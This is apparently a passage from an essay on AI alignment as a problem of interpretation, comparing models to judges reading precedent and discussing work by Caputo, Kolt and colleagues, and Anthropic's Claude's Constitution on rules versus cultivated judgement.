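Written principles also need interpretation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a model drawing on its training data to a judge drawing on precedent. When several decisions fit the precedents equally well, the judge must choose between them by appealing to something like justice or policy, and a model in the same position also needs some basis for choosing. A principle such as "be helpful" doesn't settle whether the admissions chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, because helping most users a little conflicts with helping a few a lot. Kolt and colleagues suggest adapting the methods lawyers use to interpret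 statutes, which would at least limit the readings a model could adopt.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between having a model follow clear rules and cultivating judgement and sound values that it can apply in context. It attributes most foreseeable unsafe behaviour to models with harmful values, too little knowledge, or too little wisdom to act well on good values. Azar describes the new version as a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles. A developer who takes that approach doesn't have to infer any particular user's values, but still has to decide which values the model should have and infer from a record of its answers whether it has them.
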